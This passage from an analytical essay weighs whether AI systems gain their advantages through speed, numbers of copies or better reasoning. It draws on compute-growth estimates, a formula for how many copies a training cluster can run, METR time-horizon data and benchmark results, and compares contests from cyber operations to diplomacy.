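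A side can also win a long contest without a long plan, by making many short-term decisions and correcting its course after each. With a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent encounters, it has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. Barak and Edelman's limit on prediction would matter less in such a contest, as long as feedback arrived often and no single defeat was fatal.

Their argument is more persuasive when it compares an AI strategist with people who have AI engineers and advisers, because people will not face such an AI unaided. A company with a human chief executive and excellent AI engineers might do about as well as one that AI runs entirely, depending on whether its people can tell good advice from bad. Barak and Edelman expect judging advice to be easier than producing it, as checking a proof is easier than finding one, but a ten-year strategy cannot be checked the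 way a proof can.

Researchers could test part of the claim by asking a strong model and a weak one to forecast events a week, a year and five years away. If Barak and Edelman are right, the strong model's lead should shrink as the events get more distant. Even then, a small lead might be enough to beat an opponent who can't forecast more than a month ahead.

### The contests compared

| Contest | Does the work divide? | Can a side check results in time? | Does delay lose? | Does the opponent adapt? | What counts most |
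|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking careless organisations | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Slowly | Copies |
| Attacking a well-defended network | Partly | Yes | Yes, if defenders may notice | Yes | Better reasoning, then copies |
| Defending software | Finding flaws does; installing fixes less so | Partly | Yes | Yes | Copies and quick repairs |
| Stopping missiles | Partly | Only after firing | Within seconds | Between attacks | Speed |
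| Surveillance | Yes | With a second sensor | Often | Yes, with decoys | Copies, if false alarms are rare |
| Planning a campaign | Partly | Only by fighting | Depends on how fast forces move | Yes | Better reasoning |
| Weapons research | Yes | Quickly by computer, slowly by physical test | Over months or years | Usually slowly | Copies for design, better reasoning for choosing tests |
| Mass persuasion | Yes | Yes, with surveys | Near an election | Yes | Copies with training in persuasion |
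| Crisis diplomacy | Hardly | No | Often | Yes | Better reasoning about a few people |

Experiments support the entries for cyber operations and persuasion. The entries for war and diplomacy are less certain because they rest mainly on history and on reasoning from the four features.

### How a rival can match each lead

A lead in the number of copies is usually the easiest to match, because hardware is for sale. Genewein and colleagues estimate that improvements in hardware and software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. In two years, a rival with a sixteenth of the leader's budget could afford as many copies as the leader runs today.

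By the time a rival had as many AI copies as the leader has now, the leader would have more. Genewein and colleagues note that cheaper AI encourages both attackers and defenders to use much more of it. Matching the leader's present number is enough for a task of fixed size, such as reading every document in an archive, but not for a contest in which the larger force wins. A rival with money also needs a willing seller, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

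Speed is harder to increase by buying more chips, because extra chips do little to shorten a chain of dependent steps. A rival trying to catch up needs faster chips, or a model that runs faster on the chips the rival already has. If a manufacturer sells its fastest chips to everyone, a lead in speed may last only until rivals receive them. A side that designs its own chips could keep its lead for longer.

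A rival has to discover or steal the method to match better reasoning. The Soviet Union did some of each with the atomic bomb. Its first bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American plutonium bomb using information from spies, but Soviet engineers still had to build the reactors to make the plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would similarly need hardware to run it. They would have the model's full ability at once but would not know how to make a better one.

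A rival can sometimes pay for access to a better model instead. The attackers in the NCSC's warning used illegal resellers as well as open models. A rival with such access can also use distillation to transfer some of the model's ability to a weaker one. The leader can make this harder by restricting access to its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it then gives up most of the income the model could have earned.

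Quality from specialised training may be easier to match than quality from a better general model. In the persuasion experiments, training mattered more than model size, and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) draws attention to very small, widely available models. A campaign that cannot afford the best model might therefore lose little persuasive power by training a cheap one.

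Other specialised skills require data that nobody sells. Reed argues that organisations with detailed records of real activities have more power over AI companies than they realise, and says Ukraine is already using that power. A country at peace could buy as many chips as Ukraine's allies, but it would still have no combat records showing which drones got through.

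## Are current trends making AI faster, more numerous or better at reasoning?

AI is improving in all three ways, but at very different rates. In 2026, AI agents finished software tasks several times as fast as human experts, and the effective computing power available to run them was growing about tenfold a year. The length of the tasks they could complete was doubling about every four months. The cause of these gains in ability is harder to identify, because a model can score higher by reasoning better or by using more compute on each question.

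### Speed

*Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked Mercury 2 as the fastest model of July 2026, at 939 tokens per second. The next fastest, HyperNova 60B, produced 436. A token averages about three-quarters of a word and people speak about two and a half words per second, so Mercury 2 writes about 280 times as fast as a person talks. The most capable models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were not among the four fastest. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem ran on a stronger model than any of these and averaged about 41 tokens per second.

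The advantage is much smaller when people and agents do the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete, well short of the several orders of magnitude in Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence. Agents write quickly, but they have to wait for programs to run, and reasoning models may write thousands of words before they act.

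METR attributes the agents' speed advantage largely to their taking fewer actions than people, and only partly to faster typing. Agents often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they need to look up fewer things. Some of their apparent speed therefore comes from knowledge and judgement.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of programming tests and scored two points higher. If both models produced tokens at the same rate, GPT-6 Astra would spend a third as long writing.

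### Limits on a single line of thought

A language model has to read its weights from memory to produce each token, and it normally can't start the next token until it has finished the last. Suppose a model has 80 gigabytes of weights and runs on a chip that can read 8,000 gigabytes per second. Reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds, so one copy can produce at most 100 tokens per second, even if the chip could do the arithmetic much faster.

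The owner could split the weights among ten chips that read at the same time, cutting the reading time to one millisecond. But the chips would have to exchange partial results throughout the calculation. If those exchanges took another millisecond per token, the copy would produce 500 tokens per second. A hundred chips would raise this to about 900, but no number of chips could bring it to 1,000, because the exchanges would still take a millisecond per token. This is another example of Amdahl's law.

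Engineers can shorten the exchanges, keep the weights in faster memory beside the processor, or design models that use only some of their weights for each token. Mercury 2 avoids part of the problem by drafting many tokens at once and revising them. Unlike buying more of the same chips, these methods can raise the limit.

### Growing compute and falling prices

It is much easier to add copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. They multiply three yearly factors:

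| Source of growth | Factor per year |
|---|---|
| More computing per dollar of hardware | 1.5 |
| More money spent on hardware | 2.5 |
| Less computing needed for the same result | 3 |
| All three together | 11.25, which they round down to 10 |

Each factor is uncertain. One estimate of the gain from better algorithms is sixfold a year instead of threefold, which would double the total. Spending is the factor most likely to slow, because no company can keep multiplying its budget by 2.5 every year. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply the total by 4.5 a year.

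If effective compute grew tenfold every year for ten years, it would end up ten billion times larger. Someone who can run one copy of a model today could then run ten billion copies, more than the number of people alive. Genewein and colleagues offer this as an extrapolation and say the number could be much lower, because more advanced models may need far more compute per copy and companies may use much of the new hardware for research and simulations.

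The price customers pay for a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, even faster than the cost of the computing. Genewein and colleagues attribute some of this to competition between sellers and to more efficient ways of serving many customers at once.

The best models aren't getting cheaper in the same way. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Claude Fable 5, even after Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%. OpenAI charged $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Falling prices therefore make AI with last year's level of ability plentiful, but the most capable models remain expensive.

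### How many copies can a training cluster run?

After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run copies of it. To estimate roughly how many, let *P* be the number of weights, *D* the number of tokens of training text, *T* the length of training in seconds, and *v* the number of tokens each copy produces per second.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the cluster must perform 6*PD*/*T* operations per second. Running a copy takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 2*Pv* per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

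copies = 3*D* / (*T* × *v*)

The number of copies a training cluster can run doesn't depend on the model's number of weights, because a larger model needs proportionally more computing both to train and to run. If the cluster trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, and each copy produces 100 tokens per second, it could run about 104,000 copies. Together they would produce about ten million tokens per second and would need about three and a half hours to produce the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents used on the Navier–Stokes problem.

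This calculation assumes that the chips work as efficiently when running copies as they do in training. In practice they may be only a third to a tenth as efficient, because training can process many tokens of a text at once, while a copy has to write them one at a time. At a tenth of the efficiency, the cluster could run about 10,000 copies.

Agents also read documents and program output. If each copy read ten new tokens for every token it wrote, it would need up to 11 times as much computing as it would for writing alone. The developer may also want the chips to train its next model or serve customers.

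The estimate is too low because the formula includes only the computing used to learn from text, and developers now also use a great deal for reinforcement learning. If a cluster did equal amounts of both within the same 100 days, it would be twice as powerful as the formula implies and could run twice as many copies.

The number of copies of the newest model doesn't have to grow as fast as compute. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Suppose a developer builds a cluster four times as large as its last one and trains a model with twice as many weights on twice as many tokens, in 100 days as before. The new cluster could run four times as many copies of the old model as the old cluster could, but only twice as many copies of the new model.

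### Speed and numbers compete for chips

In this calculation, the cluster produces a fixed number of tokens per second, so its owner has to trade the number of copies against their speed. The cluster could run 100,000 copies at 100 tokens per second each, or 10,000 copies at 1,000 tokens per second each.

Fast copies are even more expensive to run on real chips. A chip can read a set of weights once and use them to produce a token for every copy it is running. But each copy also needs memory for the text it is working on, which the chip has to read separately. Suppose each copy needs one gigabyte of this memory on the chip in the earlier example.

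| Copies on the chip | Data read for each round of tokens | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 GB | 99 | 99 |
| 20 | 100 GB | 80 | 1,600 |
| 80 | 160 GB | 50 | 4,000 |

Running 80 copies instead of one halves the speed of each but multiplies total output by 40. An owner who wants the most work for the money will therefore run many fairly slow copies and pay for speed only when a deadline or an opponent makes it worthwhile. Copies that work with longer texts need more memory, so fewer fit on a chip.

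### Quality: longer tasks

METR measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. To estimate how long each task takes a person, METR has skilled professionals do the tasks as contractors. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's speed, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in much less time.

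Time horizons measure reasoning better than they measure the number of AIs, because METR chooses tasks that people can't easily split into separate parts. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task might be debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since increased. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had already estimated a new model's horizon at half that.

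| Model | When | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Spring 2025 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Summer 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About one working week |

The last figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 22-fold in the year and a half after o3, doubling about every four months.

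The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

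The same proportional increase in task length can add much more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated progress while models were moving through the shorter range, but it doesn't account for the later growth from two hours to a week.

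A horizon also doesn't show which tasks an agent can do. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A few more copies and a good verifier would help with the tasks that had mixed results, but the tasks it always failed probably need a better model.

### Quality outside tidy tests

METR's tasks are easier than most work because they have clear instructions and a computer can usually score them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The METR trend implied that agents using the best models of September 2026 should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the task length in OpenAI's data and 177 times the length in Google's, so the real figures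 would be about 12 and nine minutes. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the gaps shrank to 33-fold and 41-fold.

A gap this large probably has several causes. METR times people who are new to a task, as an outside contractor would be, whereas employees know their company's code and might finish in one hour a task that takes a newcomer eight. Real requests can also be vague or impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests at some length were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at that length. These explanations weaken the comparison, but they don't refute Naam's point that a horizon measured on tidy tasks is a poor estimate of how much of an employee's work an agent can take over.

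In its November update, METR also tested models' judgement. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR's rating for test design has risen from "clearly below the bar" for the best models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. But Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

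The largest gains have been in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of very hard problems run by Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, the best score in Phan and colleagues' paper of the same name was 8% in early 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though with the help of tools.

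AI systems also solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's result that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps and no fewer. Many researchers had expected *n*<sup>2</sup>. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (Huiberts, 2026) reports AI solutions to what she considers the two big open problems in optimisation. Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations.

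These results are strong evidence that AI systems can reason in ways that people had not managed in practice. But as the Navier–Stokes run illustrates, a solved problem doesn't show how much of the success came from one copy's reasoning and how much from long searches by many copies.

The same models can still fail at questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 such questions, starting from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text problems.

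The questions were chosen to be difficult for AI, so these error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Still, even a small error rate can ruin a long job. Agents can complete week-long software tasks partly because they can test and fix their work. But when they misread a picture, they may get no sign that anything is wrong, and more thinking time doesn't seem to help much.

### Is progress in ability speeding up?

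METR also found that model capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

If so, the copies and speed that developers already have are producing better models. But outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. It adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

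### Did the gains come from better models or more computing per answer?

Toby Ord argues in a series of essays, summarized in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that most of the recent gains in AI reasoning came from using much more compute each time a model runs (inference compute). He thinks reinforcement learning improves models much less efficiently than training on text, partly because a model may write thousands of tokens before getting feedback on whether its answer was right. He estimates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute helps about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

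A developer pays for better weights once, but pays for extra reasoning on every question. If a model needs ten times as many tokens to reach a higher score, a cluster running 100,000 copies will answer only as many questions as 10,000 copies did before. A rival with a slightly weaker model and enough chips might also match the score by running its own model longer on each question.

Ord also suspects that the cost of running agents is rising even faster than the length of the tasks they complete, though he accepts that the cost data are limited and show only a noisy trend. A participant in the thread noted that if agents simply replaced paid hours of human work, a task twice as long would justify at most twice the cost, but thought this too simple because a more capable model might be worth disproportionately more.

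Falling prices suggest that models themselves have improved too. If more thinking were the only source of progress, the price of reaching a given score would fall only as fast as hardware prices, by a factor of about 1.5 a year. It has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, which leaves a factor of about 3 to 9 to explain. Competition and better serving explain some of that, but some must come from models that do more with the same computing.

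More direct evidence comes from tests in which a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.5 in this way on 37 sets of questions. In most sets, the answer was a single token.

| Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, visual patterns | 28% | 92% |
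| ARC-AGI-2, harder visual patterns | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Graduate-level science | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as the other model on 33 of the 37 sets, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. This can't be the result of longer written reasoning, because neither model produced any.

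The corresponding time horizon is much less certain. GPT-6 Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the sets, so there were too few hard questions to show the limit of its ability. The testers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from two hours to four days and assumed that the model would fail them all. This gave a range of eight minutes to an hour, and they thought 15 to 40 minutes most likely. Without the imaginary tasks, the estimate was several hours. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was three minutes, but its range of 50 seconds to an hour overlaps GPT-6 Astra's. The testers had earlier forecast that such horizons would pass seven minutes by 2028.

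Two models can use the same number of tokens but different amounts of computing. GPT-6 Astra may have more weights than GPT-5.5, or use more of them for each token. In that case, the improvement would still be a gain in quality by the usual definition, but it would come partly from a larger model, which costs more to run.

The testers also found that GPT-6 Astra could use extra computation without writing out any reasoning. When they appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition mathematics question, its score rose by about 12 points. The numbers contained no information about the answer, but they gave the model more places to do calculations in parallel. The amount of computation behind a single answer token can therefore vary.

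### How to tell the two apart

The best way to separate the two causes is to test an older and a newer model at several budgets. If the newer model does better at every budget, the model has improved. If both models would score the same with the same budget and the newer one simply uses more, the gain comes from extra inference compute. Suppose the results were as follows:

| | 10,000 tokens per question | 100,000 tokens per question |
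|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 50% |
| Newer model | 45% | 65% |

If people used the older model with 10,000 tokens and now use the newer one with 100,000, their success rate has risen by 25 percentage points. Changing the model first adds five points and then raising the token budget adds 20, so extra thinking seems to account for 80% of the gain. Raising the budget first adds ten points and then changing the model adds 15, so the model seems to account for 60%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the newer model makes better use of long reasoning, so part of the gain requires both the newer model and the larger budget.

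So even if Ord's conclusion is right about how much extra thinking improved new models, it doesn't show that old models could have caught up by thinking for longer. Testing that would require giving the old models the larger thinking budget.

Such tests should also compare models at equal computing, so a newer model that used twice as much computing per token would get half as many tokens. Developers seldom publish these figures for their best models, and prices are a poor substitute because they include profits. GPT-6 Astra looks less impressive when measured by price than by tokens. On the programming tests, it used fewer tokens at a higher price, so it cost about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored two points higher. On Artificial Analysis' broader index, the two models scored the same and GPT-6 Astra cost more.

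The evidence therefore suggests that some recent gains came from using more compute per answer, as Ord argues, and others from better models. Models of the same ability have become much cheaper, and GPT-6 Astra can answer many questions that GPT-5.5 could not when neither uses written reasoning. But many of the highest scores also depend on long reasoning, large budgets or both. Nobody has published the comparisons that would show how much better models and extra compute each contributed to solving the open problems of autumn 2026.

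Ord expects developers to return partly to training on more text, because he doubts that companies can keep increasing reinforcement learning at the recent rate or that customers can afford ever longer reasoning. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicted that the tenfold yearly growth in task length would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.
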